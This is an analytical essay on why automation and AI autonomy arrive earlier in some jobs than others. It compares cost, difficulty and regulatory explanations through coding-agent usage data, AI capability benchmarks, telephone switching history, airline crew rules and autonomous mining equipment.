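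Claude was used about 3% more for tasks with a 1% higher average cost. Computing and mathematical tasks, for instance, cost over 50% more than sales tasks and made up 44% of the sample. But when Appel and colleagues compared tasks from the same broad occupational group, with similar patterns of collaboration between people and Claude, a 1% higher cost went with 0.29% less use. At that rate, a 10% price cut would raise use by only about 3%. They concluded that the model's capabilities and the economic value of automating a task mattered more than the price.

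This shows that the price of using AI had little influence on what these customers used it for. It is much weaker evidence about the cost explanation as a whole, in which price is only one term of the yearly gain. Suppose Claude does a job that would take $30 of an employee's time. If the fee rises by half, from 20 cents to 30 cents, the customer's gain falls by about 0.3%. Most customers would hardly notice, even if they cared only about money. The "economic value" in Appel and colleagues' conclusion includes the labour saving, which is also part of the cost explanation.

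The sample is also limited to one supplier and to tasks that customers had already chosen to give Claude, so it leaves out tasks they rejected as too expensive or too hard. A task's cost also depends partly on its value, since customers have more reason to supply long documents and accept long answers when the result matters. Appel and colleagues call their comparison of similar tasks preliminary.

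Fees may no longer be small for the heaviest users. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents, which would come to $5.75 million over 250 working days. A similar study of such users might well find that price matters more, although a company that supplies its own models, as OpenAI does, may treat these bills differently than an ordinary customer would.

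### Software agents

Software agents are the strongest example for the difficulty explanation. Programming was one of the first jobs in which general-purpose AI agents worked for long periods without approval. If the cost of idle capital determined the order, it should have been among the last jobs people handed over. A programmer's laptop might cost $2,000 and last four years. At the same 8% return as the haul truck, its capital charge is $660 a year, so leaving it idle for 16 hours wastes about $1.20. The computing clusters that run the agents are very expensive, but a customer who pays by use loses nothing when an agent is idle.

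Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of each turn by its coding agent, Claude Code, which is the time the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Half of turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had largely stopped checking actions in advance and stepped in when something went wrong.

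Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. An instruction set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

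Users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, also began to delegate more. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who asked for a task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

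Not all of this is autonomous control, since a programmer who turns off approvals but watches the screen is still supervising. In its first study, Anthropic found that 73% of the actions agents took through its interface for developers appeared to have a person involved in some way. Its later study excludes the clearest cases of autonomous control, agents that run with nobody in the session, although Anthropic says they account for a substantial share of activity. The published figures therefore probably understate how much software work AI already does unsupervised.

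Idle capital cannot explain why programming was automated early, and task difficulty explains it better than wages do. Code is easy to test, and most of what an agent needs to know is already in the files. Programmers are well paid, but many other desk jobs also combine high pay with cheap equipment. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions in Anthropic's first study, while finance, sales and several other fields each accounted for no more than a few percent. Counting actions exaggerates software's share because programming takes many small steps, but the gap is large enough that wages seem unlikely to explain it.

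Some of the same evidence counts against a pure difficulty explanation, because how much people supervised agents depended on more than whether the agents could do the job. The longest turns lengthened smoothly over time. They should have jumped whenever a better model came out if capability alone determined how long people left agents to work. Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. People also took some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical in a long task, and because experienced users probably take on more of the complex ones.

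### Measuring difficulty independently

The difficulty explanation is circular if the only evidence that highway freight is hard is that its automation came late. Supporters can point out that a loaded truck at full speed needs a long distance to stop, while a city taxi can usually pull over within seconds. That may well make highway driving harder, but the evidence would be stronger if someone measured difficulty independently of which service came first.

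Exposure scores only partly avoid the problem. The researchers who judged occupations for Frey and Osborne knew which jobs computers had already changed. Michael Webb later scored jobs by comparing their descriptions with the text of patents. Companies tend to patent inventions they expect to make money from, so his scores may reflect potential savings as well as difficulty.

METR measures what AI agents can do, independently of how widely they are adopted. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon indicates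 how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and put the best models' horizon at around 50 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) put it at about a working week by November 2026, with a doubling every 3.6 months. The figures are consistent, since growing from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes between five and six doublings, or about 20 months at that rate.

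How long a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty increased steadily outside that range. Tasks of similar length also vary widely in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5, a 2025 model, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

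A more serious problem is that the tasks in METR's main set are self-contained and mostly scored by computer, so they leave out much of the work that AI should find hardest if the argument about checking is right. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on this scale with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the gap is large enough to matter.

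Testing AI on real work avoids this bias. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. If researchers ran tests like this in many more workplaces, they could rank desk jobs by difficulty without knowing which ones firms had automated.

For driving and other physical work, the nearest equivalent is how often a system needs help. Comparing two jobs this way would be fair only if the same developer ran similar hardware and software on both, with the same rules for when staff should step in. Otherwise, a cautious company's highway trucks could appear to face a harder task than a bolder company's taxis just because its staff stepped in sooner.

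## The case that consequences, rules and organisation set the order

Sometimes a machine could do a job well and save its owner money, but a person still does it. A mistake might kill bystanders, a regulator might forbid the system, or the job might be so connected to other work that removing one person means reorganising the whole operation. On this view, these obstacles determine when AI takes over control, and the cost of idle machinery matters only once they are gone.

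### Slow adoption where mistakes are serious

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to use those products as separate stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen. People therefore need not suddenly let models do much more when the models' abilities jump. They expect the process to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around it, nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station.

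They argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are serious. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They think a major reason is safety, because testers cannot anticipate every condition in which a complex model will be used. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection.

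Such software mostly advises people and doesn't run equipment, so driving is a closer comparison. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round safe. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, serious consequences also make a task harder to learn, which makes this explanation harder to separate from task difficulty.

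The essay's claims have held up unevenly. It said AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest, which is no longer true. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, named after the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with three colleagues that there was mounting evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help. Rapid adoption in programming fits their argument about safety, since programmers can usually throw away bad code before anyone relies on it. It fits less well with their claim that organisations take decades to adapt.

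Their critics mostly dispute other parts of the essay. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI would affect jobs slowly but was more worried about its dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that the two arguments are separate, and that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one. Neither criticism bears much on which industries will hand over control first.

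### Who pays for an accident

The yearly gain from autonomy, as defined earlier, already subtracts the owner's expected losses. It leaves out harm to other people unless the owner has to pay for it, and liability law largely determines how much the owner pays.

Suppose autonomy gives the hypothetical haul truck an extra 0.5% chance each year of an accident that does $60 million of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is $300,000 a year. Before paying for any of that harm, the owner would gain $244,000 a year from autonomy if output stayed the same. An owner who had to pay for all the harm would therefore lose $56,000 a year by automating, while one who paid for only a fifth of it would still gain $184,000. The same truck could become driverless in one country but not in another, depending on how much of the harm owners have to pay for.

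Narayanan and Kapoor point out that steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners once competed by neglecting safety, because the harm fell on other people. Regulation ended this by making the companies pay for the harm. In self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and leads the market, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and shut down. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that differences in safety partly explain these outcomes, but a handful of companies is too few to be sure.

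Autonomy also concentrates the risk. The vehicles in an autonomous fleet usually share the same software, so a regulator may stop all of them after a single crash, whereas one careless driver doesn't take a company's other drivers off the road.

Liability fits within the cost explanation because it turns harm into a cost that a large enough saving can outweigh. A safety rule works differently if it sets a minimum that applies however large the saving. When a regulator requires a system to be at least as safe as the crew it replaces, the owner's profit doesn't affect the decision. AI then takes over first where developers can prove it is safe, and costs matter mainly because a larger saving justifies spending more on the proof.

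A rule can also require a person's involvement without keeping that person in control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when a person must approve every action, approval usually becomes a formality, or a less safe competitor wins the business.

### Ninety years to replace telephone operators

The best-documented example of an organisation taking decades to adopt an available machine comes from the telephone. Early calls went through an operator, who joined two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that could do this. According to one story, he did so because the local operator was married to a competitor and was diverting his calls.

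AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, but didn't replace its last local operators until 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why the change took so long.

Part of the first delay was technical. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it was neither much cheaper nor better than operators. The machines took about another decade to match operators for speed and accuracy. In 1917 AT&T began advising its local companies to install them in large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators.

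The rest of the business also depended on operators. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had trouble. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. They could not enter the name on a dial with only digits, so engineers added letters to let them spell the start of it. AT&T also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire exchanges, teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new prices.

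Feigenbaum and Gross model the problem as a firm in which every activity depends on one central task, as billing and customer service depended on connecting calls. Each activity costs 1 before any savings. Automating the activity saves α/2, and automating the central task saves another α/2. The firm saves a further β if it does both by hand or both by machine.

| What the firm automates | Cost of each activity | If α = 0.20 and β = 0.15 |
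|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β | 0.85 |
| Only the central task | 1 − α/2 | 0.90 |
| Everything | 1 − α − β | 0.65 |

In this example, automating only the central task raises costs, because the machine doesn't fit the work around it. This happens whenever β is greater than α/2. Automating everything would cut costs by nearly a quarter, but the firm must pay to convert every activity. It may therefore leave a useful machine unused for years and then convert all its activities at once.

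Census records show that when a small or medium-sized city switched to dial, the number of operators fell by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%, while telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. This is good evidence that the operators' task was tied to others, but we can't tell from it how many years those ties delayed AT&T, because the machines were improving over the same period.

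Costs explain the next 60 years better. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. As a city's network grew, operators had to reach more switchboard positions and learn more exchange names, and each new subscriber cost more to serve. If the cost of manual service is proportional to the number of possible connections, automating a network ten times larger saves about a hundred times as much. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least partly converted to dial. The share was 79% for the next 50, 31% for cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest.

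This supports the cost explanation, since one company with access to the same technology mostly automated first where it saved the most. However, the savings in big cities came from needing fewer operators, not from recovering idle hours. Idle equipment may have mattered more in the countryside. A few small independent companies there adopted Strowger's system before AT&T did, especially where they struggled to provide operators around the clock. Without a night operator, the lines were useless until morning. But small companies probably also had less to reorganise, so organisation could also explain their early start.

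Regulation seems to have mattered less. The rules on AT&T's profits encouraged it to buy equipment, because it could use the expense to justify higher prices. Britain and Australia both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912. Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia in 1991. State postal services ran the telephones in both countries under quite different rules from AT&T's, yet the delays were similar.

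### Why airliners still have two pilots

Airliners still have two pilots in the cockpit, although autopilots have done much of the routine flying for decades. If the most capital-intensive machines lost their operators first, airliners should have been among the earliest. An airliner that cost $150 million and lasted 25 years would have a capital charge of $18 million a year at an 8% return. With two pilots on duty, its capital intensity would be $75 million per operator, 15 times that of the haul truck.

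The theory of idle capital can explain part of this. Airlines already employ enough pilots to fly by day and night, so an aircraft on the ground is usually waiting for passengers, maintenance or its next departure. Removing pilots would recover few hours, so the utilisation gap is close to zero.

Removing a pilot from the cockpit would still save wages. If the aircraft flies 4,500 hours a year and each pilot flies 800, the airline needs between five and six pilots to fill each seat. At $250,000 per pilot, removing one seat would save about $1.4 million a year, four times the labour saving on the haul truck. If a crash cost the airline $1 billion, this saving would pay for one extra crash per aircraft about every 700 years, or every 3.2 million flying hours. Fatal airline accidents are now so rare that an extra crash that often would multiply their rate several times. A regulator would never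 accept that, even if the airline saved money overall.

Manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider a smaller change, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. A pilot would still be at the controls, so this would not be autonomous control. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the idea for EASA in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, using a survey, interviews and two simulator experiments. They concluded that nobody could currently show that it was as safe as flying with two pilots throughout.

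Much of the second pilot's job is to watch the first. In one simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated, and sensors aren't yet as reliable as a pilot, especially when the signs are subtle. In one of the simulator experiments, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the other pilot returned. A pilot woken in an emergency may also think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. Toilet breaks are a problem too, since healthy pilots take one about every two hours and the planned solo periods last up to two and a half hours.

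Rutten and colleagues found a lack of proof that removing one of the two pilots would be safe, not proof that it would be dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of some of the planned systems, and one of the experiments had few participants. But the rules require whoever wants to remove a pilot to prove that it is safe, so both pilots stay while the evidence is uncertain. The rules also determine whether the change would pay. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' flying hours. Driving-hours rules similarly affect what a driverless truck is worth.

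EASA agreed that smaller crews could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as two pilots in current cockpits. It will concentrate on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights, and may reconsider smaller crews if experience on those flights shows a safety benefit. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) notes that this was no surprise, because EASA had said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change first. EASA remains open to automation, and by September 2026 it was moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

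The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also requires two pilots on airliners. It recently ended a 40-year-old exemption that let about 1,250 business jets fly with one pilot (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). Aviation Week's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citations* attributes the decision to safety concerns and widespread failure to comply with training and operating requirements. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, later said that more training and changes to the aircraft could justify reconsidering the decision (Ryan, 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*).

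The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, is still working out how its treaties apply to aircraft with no pilot on board. In *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation*, Thome (2026) reports that the agency's legal committee wants to avoid a patchwork of national rules.

Unions are another obstacle. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign to keep two pilots on every passenger flight. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* accuses manufacturers and airlines of cutting costs to the detriment of passengers. The federation has jobs to protect, but two pilots can still check each other's work. Unions can also delay automation without a regulator's help, as dockworkers' unions do through agreements at some ports.

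European rules allow a single pilot on some small turboprops but require two on every passenger jet. More expensive aircraft therefore tend to need larger crews, which is the reverse of what price alone would predict. This is probably because they carry more people. But serious consequences don't protect a job permanently. Airliners once carried a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer, and all three jobs disappeared as equipment took over the work.

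### Closed sites

A company that owns a mine or a warehouse avoids many of these obstacles. Few outsiders are near its machines, so an accident is most likely to hurt its own staff or damage its own property. Safety inspectors still have authority, but the company sets the traffic rules, trains everyone on the site and can try a new system in one area first. AT&T had less freedom, even though it owned its network and made its own equipment, because it could not automate until millions of customers learned to dial.

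Closed sites also tend to have easier tasks and more expensive machines, so early automation there is poor evidence for any single explanation. If researchers compared a hundred mines with a hundred road fleets and found that expensive vehicles went driverless first, the vehicles' cost might still have had no effect.

Comparing cheap and expensive machines on the same closed site would keep the rules and the owner the same. Comparing one type of truck on private and public roads would keep the price the same, although the task is harder on public roads.

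Driverless taxis show that AI can take over control without a closed site. This explanation can also explain why they arrived before driverless freight, because a 36-tonne truck at 65 miles an hour has over 80 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne taxi at 30. Truck drivers also have other work. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy, who describes drivers inspecting their vehicles twice a day, securing loads, making repairs and dealing with paperwork. A driverless taxi company can design its depots and staffing around the car from the start, while a freight company has to find someone else to do this work. The explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if someone had predicted this order before the taxis arrived.

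### Evidence that would count against this view

Rules are the easiest part to test, because countries change them at different times. If owners in strict and lenient countries automate the same machines at about the same time, rules aren't holding them back. The telephone's similar delays in three countries are such evidence. If regulators approved a smaller airline crew and changed the limits on flying hours, but airlines still kept the second pilot, rules would not explain that case either. Liability should also delay automation more where owners must pay for more of the harm.

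To test whether entanglement sets the order, researchers could count how many other jobs depend on each task before it is automated. If it does, tasks with more connections should be automated later than tasks with similar savings but fewer connections. But AT&T converted the big cities first because they saved the most, even though they had the most complicated networks and needed the lettered dial. Entanglement may help to explain why AT&T started late, but not the order in which it converted its cities.

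The view is hard to refute as a whole because it combines several obstacles. If a new law doesn't speed up adoption, supporters of the view can blame liability. If insurance solves that and adoption is still slow, they can blame the way the company organises its work. They could make the view easier to test by naming the main obstacle in each industry in advance and predicting how soon owners will automate once it is gone.

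## Mines: do the most expensive machines go first?

An open-pit mine has machines of very different prices on one site, under one owner and one safety regulator. Where the trucks are driverless, a person usually still operates the shovel that loads them, even though it costs several times as much as any one truck. This is not the order we would expect if the cost of idle machinery determined where AI takes over control, because the machines that waste the most money while waiting for an operator would then have been automated first.

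### How the trucks drive themselves

A driverless haulage system covers a whole site. According to *Mine Planning and Selection of Autonomous Trucks* (Price, Cornelius and colleagues, 2020), it needs trucks with radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and precise satellite positioning. It also needs software that tracks and commands every vehicle, a radio network that reaches all the working areas, and a team of controllers and support staff. The trucks need few new parts for steering or braking, because most modern haul trucks already turn the driver's movements into electronic signals, and the software can send the same signals.

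On each trip, the software assigns a truck to a shovel and plans its route along surveyed roads. It reserves the stretch of road just ahead of the truck. Screens in other vehicles show this stretch as a "permission line". The truck follows the line, waits its turn at the shovel, takes its load to a crusher or dump, and returns. If its sensors detect a fallen rock or another vehicle in the way, it stops.

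A BBC reporter toured Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi iron ore mine in Western Australia for *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. The driverless trucks there work inside a gated zone. Before a staffed vehicle enters, a controller checks by radio that it shows up in the system. The software then draws a virtual bubble around the vehicle, and the trucks slow down or stop when they come near it. Every vehicle also has an emergency button that can halt the system.

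The controllers sit in Perth, about 1,500 km away, and each monitors about 25 trucks. CiDi, a Chinese supplier, says one person can monitor around 100 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*). This is autonomous control because nobody approves each movement or stands by at the truck.

Owners also alter their mines to suit the trucks. Price and colleagues estimate that haul roads for driverless trucks are about 15% wider than ordinary ones. Mines also move the earth banks back from T-junctions, because the sensors can mistake a bank for an obstacle. A site usually takes about a year to get full use out of the system, while staff program the routes and learn to work alongside the trucks.

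### Five kinds of machine on one site

The table compares the main machines at a large open-pit iron ore operation. Manufacturers rarely publish prices, so the price comparisons are rough.

| Machine | Price | Hours lost for lack of an operator | Task | Control in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haul truck | About $5 million to $6 million | Breaks and shift changes | Repeated trips on surveyed roads | Autonomous at many large mines |
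| Blast-hole drill | Similar to a truck | Breaks and shift changes | Holes in a planned pattern | Autonomous at some large mines |
| Shovel or large excavator | Several times a truck | Few, if a relief operator steps in | Digging into a pile that keeps changing | Operator in the cab or at a remote desk |
| Dozer | Less than a truck | Breaks, though it often waits for work | Pushing, levelling and clearing up | Mostly an operator, sometimes remote |
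| Ore train | Several times a truck | Driver changes | Controlling speed on a fixed track | Mostly autonomous at Rio Tinto |

The installations that owners have made public follow a similar order. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, counted 183 autonomous or semi-autonomous fleets up to 2022. Surface haul trucks and underground loaders were the most common, followed by surface drills, and dozers were less common. The underground loaders were only semi-autonomous, which usually means the machine drives itself through the tunnels but a person fills the bucket by remote control.

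Drills fit both the cost and the difficulty explanations. They are expensive, and their software is given the position of each hole in advance. In 2024 Rio Tinto had nearly 40 autonomous drills, which people directed from Perth. *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (Singh, 2026) reports that the manufacturer Epiroc had 3,900 driverless machines in use at the end of 2025, although the total may include trucks, since Epiroc also converted the truck fleet at Roy Hill. In September 2026 its competitor Sandvik showed a concept drill that has no cab and changes its own bits. Dozers also fit both explanations, because they are cheaper than trucks and their work is more varied.

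Ore trains were automated later than either their cost or their simplicity would predict. A train with several locomotives and a couple of hundred wagons ties up far more capital per driver than a truck does, and it doesn't need steering. Yet Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks in 2008, and its trains didn't make their first long run with nobody on board until 2017. Mining Technology reports that representatives of Australia's national rail safety regulator helped to supervise that 100 km run. A railway leaves the mine and crosses public roads, and a loaded ore train takes a very long distance to stop. The delay therefore seems to come from safety regulation and the harm a crash could cause, though this evidence is from only one company's railway.

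Water carts provide a better test of the cost explanation. These trucks spray the haul roads to keep dust down, and some are ordinary haul trucks with a tank in place of the tray. They use the same roads as haul trucks and cost roughly as much. Rio Tinto was still trialling its first driverless water cart when it already had more than 360 driverless haul trucks. Deciding how much to spray makes the task slightly harder, but Caterpillar had already built a system that does this.

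The main difference is probably financial, since a mine needs only a few water carts and running one for longer doesn't deliver more ore. Light vehicles are even further behind in automation. Leonida reports in *Mining's Autonomous Ambitions* that Komatsu and Toyota were only testing a driverless utility truck in 2024. It takes its commands from Komatsu's haulage system, so much of the technology already existed, but a utility truck is cheap and usually carries someone with work to do at the destination.

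### Why the shovel still has an operator

In 2024 Fortescue, another Australian iron ore company, agreed to buy 475 machines from the manufacturer Liebherr. Leonida lists about 360 battery-electric trucks, 55 electric excavators and 60 battery-powered dozers, of which only the trucks were to work autonomously.

At China's newest sites, people still control the shovels, but they do it remotely. In April 2025, an operator in a control room at the Heidaigou coal mine was using a joystick to load driverless trucks with a 700-tonne shovel, according to Li, Yuan and Zhu (2025) in *Robots revolutionizing risky mining operations*. China Daily's *Smart technology makes coal mining safer and more efficient in Shanxi* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at another mine, where the shovel operator also sends each loaded truck on its way. In December 2025, the Weijiamao coal mine opened a system that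 keeps staff out of the main production areas, though the shovels still have remote operators. China Daily's *Ordos launches China's first unmanned smart mine coordination system* (2025) calls it the country's first system of its kind.

Remote control doesn't count as autonomous control. Komatsu said in 2024 that it hoped to offer full autonomy for its shovels, excavators and loaders within a decade. As of late 2026, no large commercial pit appears to have main shovels that dig autonomously.

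Researchers have worked on automating shovels for too long for a lack of interest to explain the slow progress. *Shovel Loading Automation*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists the agency's work dating back to 2004, four years before Komatsu's haulage system went on sale. One project used a one-seventh scale model to show how a system could guide trucks into position beside a shovel. More than 20 years later, Yao, Li and colleagues still describe irregular piles of ore as a significant challenge in *Multi-objective optimization of electric shovel excavation trajectories*. Price and colleagues point out that an autonomous digger must also avoid overloading the truck or slipping off the ledge it works from.

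The remote-controlled shovels are particularly good evidence for the difficulty explanation. They already have the cameras, radio links and electronic controls that an autonomous shovel would need, and their owners have reorganised the work around an empty cab. The missing part is software that digs well enough.

This rules out the simplest version of the cost explanation, in which the most expensive machine goes first. Using the full yearly gain defined earlier doesn't solve the problem, because a mine owner would still gain more from automating a shovel than a truck, before the cost of the system. Suppose a shovel costs $25 million, lasts 20 years and has to earn an 8% return. Its capital charge is then $3.25 million a year. If autonomy raised its running time from 6,000 to 6,700 hours a year with output fixed, the extra hours would be worth about $340,000. The labour saving would be about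 the same as for a truck, since each has one operator at a time.

A supplier, however, can sell far more truck systems than shovel systems, and can spread the cost of development over all of them. Fortescue's order, for example, contains between six and seven trucks for each excavator. By the truck figures worked out below, automating those trucks would save the owner about $2.8 million a year, compared with about $660,000 for the shovel. The cost explanation can therefore predict that trucks will be automated first, but only if we count the savings across a supplier's whole market.

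Mines can also keep a shovel busy without automating it. In a practice called hot-seating, a relief operator runs the machine during the regular operator's breaks. A shovel needs only one relief operator, while its trucks would all need relief at about the same time. The shovel's utilisation gap may therefore be much smaller than the 700 hours assumed above.

Driverless trucks increase the value of removing the shovel's operator. When the shovel stops for a break, its trucks stop too. With six or seven trucks waiting, the idle equipment carries capital charges of about $10 million a year, compared with $3.25 million for the shovel alone. Vermeer (2026), in *Towards Smarter Haulage Operations in an Open-Pit Limestone Mine*, found a similar dependence in a simulation of a German quarry. Adding one driverless truck or one driverless loader gained little, because the staffed machines around it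 still took breaks. A driverless machine that dug the rock and carried it to the crusher raised output by nearly 8%, because it could keep working during those breaks.

If the cost explanation is even partly right, mines with fully driverless truck fleets should be the first to buy autonomous shovels once the technology works. For now, many displaced truck drivers have moved to machines that still need operators. Rio Tinto retrained some of its drivers to run excavators, loaders and dozers.

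### What mine owners gain

The most widely cited figures come from the companies themselves. Rio Tinto estimated that each of its autonomous trucks ran about 700 hours more than a conventional truck in 2017, with load-and-haul costs about 15% lower per unit. The figures are dated, since only about 20% of its nearly 400 trucks in the region were autonomous then, compared with 84% by 2024 and about 90% in 2026. Rio Tinto also compared different trucks in the same year. If the driverless trucks were newer or worked in easier pits, that would explain some of the difference.

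The head of Rio Tinto's mines in the region later estimated the productivity gain at about 15%, but he gave safety as the main reason for introducing the trucks. Safer trucks reduce expected losses in the gain formula, so this motive is compatible with the cost explanation. It has little to do with idle machinery, however.

In *An interactive simulation model to compare an autonomous haulage truck system*, Parreira simulated part of a real mine with two shovels and checked the staffed version of the model against four days of records from February 2010. In the simulation, autonomy raised output by 21.3% because the trucks spent more of their time working. They drove more slowly than people did, but they didn't have to gather at a parking area for breaks, and they spent 28.7% less time in queues.

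In Parreira's economic comparison, seven driverless trucks did the work of nine staffed ones and earned an after-tax return of 48.7% a year on the extra investment. With a gain of 21.3%, matching nine staffed trucks would take 7.4 driverless ones, so the two results agree only roughly. Price and colleagues attribute the same figures, 21% and seven trucks for nine, to a study of real truck data. The match is so close that the figures probably come from Parreira's simulation rather than from independent evidence.

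Field measurements by anyone other than owners and suppliers are hard to find. One of the less flattering company figures comes from Heidaigou, whose deputy director told Li and colleagues that the driverless trucks are 85% as efficient as human drivers. If this means output per hour, each truck must run nearly 18% longer to match a staffed one. Price and colleagues report that mines typically schedule staffed trucks for 5,000 to 6,000 hours a year and driverless ones for up to 7,000. Going from 6,000 to 7,000 hours adds a little under 17%, so with trucks like Heidaigou's, the owner would save on drivers but get almost no extra output.

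### Wages or extra hours

Published figures allow a more realistic estimate than the invented haul truck. ENR's *Bauma 2025* values Fortescue's order at $2.8 billion, an average of $5.9 million per machine. That average is only a rough guide to the price of a truck, because the order also includes excavators and dozers and Fortescue designs the trucks' batteries itself. At $5.9 million, the capital charge over ten years at an 8% return would be about $1.06 million a year.

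*Haulage Optimisation*, an Australian paper on the cost of running mine trucks, puts the wages of two drivers at A$260,000 a year, or roughly US$87,000 each. In 2018 a Caterpillar manager quoted by Price and colleagues said that a staffed truck needs about four and a half people, and that driverless sites had fallen below 0.8 per truck. At that wage, removing 3.7 people per truck would save about US$320,000 a year.

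The table compares this with the capital saved when output is fixed and the owner needs fewer trucks.

| Hours per year, before and after | Capital saving per truck | Labour saving per truck |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 → 6,700 (Rio Tinto's 700 extra hours) | $111,000 | $320,000 |
| 6,000 → 7,000 | $152,000 | $320,000 |
| 5,000 → 7,000 | $303,000 | $320,000 |

The labour saving is larger in every row, though only slightly for a truck that used to run just 5,000 hours. The wage figure may also be too low, because it probably leaves out flights and housing for staff at remote mines.

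The result changes if the mine is short of trucks. A truck that carries 290 tonnes and makes two trips an hour moves 580 tonnes an hour. If it runs 700 extra hours, as at Rio Tinto, those hours would be worth as much as the drivers' wages at a margin of about 80 cents per tonne of rock. Iron ore has sold for around $100 a tonne in recent years, so such a mine could easily earn more than that, even if most of the rock it moves is waste.

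Such a shortage is unlikely to last, because the mine can buy another truck and staff it. The truck's capital and crew would cost about $240 per operating hour, or about $170,000 for 700 hours. Once trucks and drivers are available at normal prices, an owner has no reason to value the extra hours at more than that. Price and colleagues also warn that when haulage increases, the processing plant can become the new limit on output.

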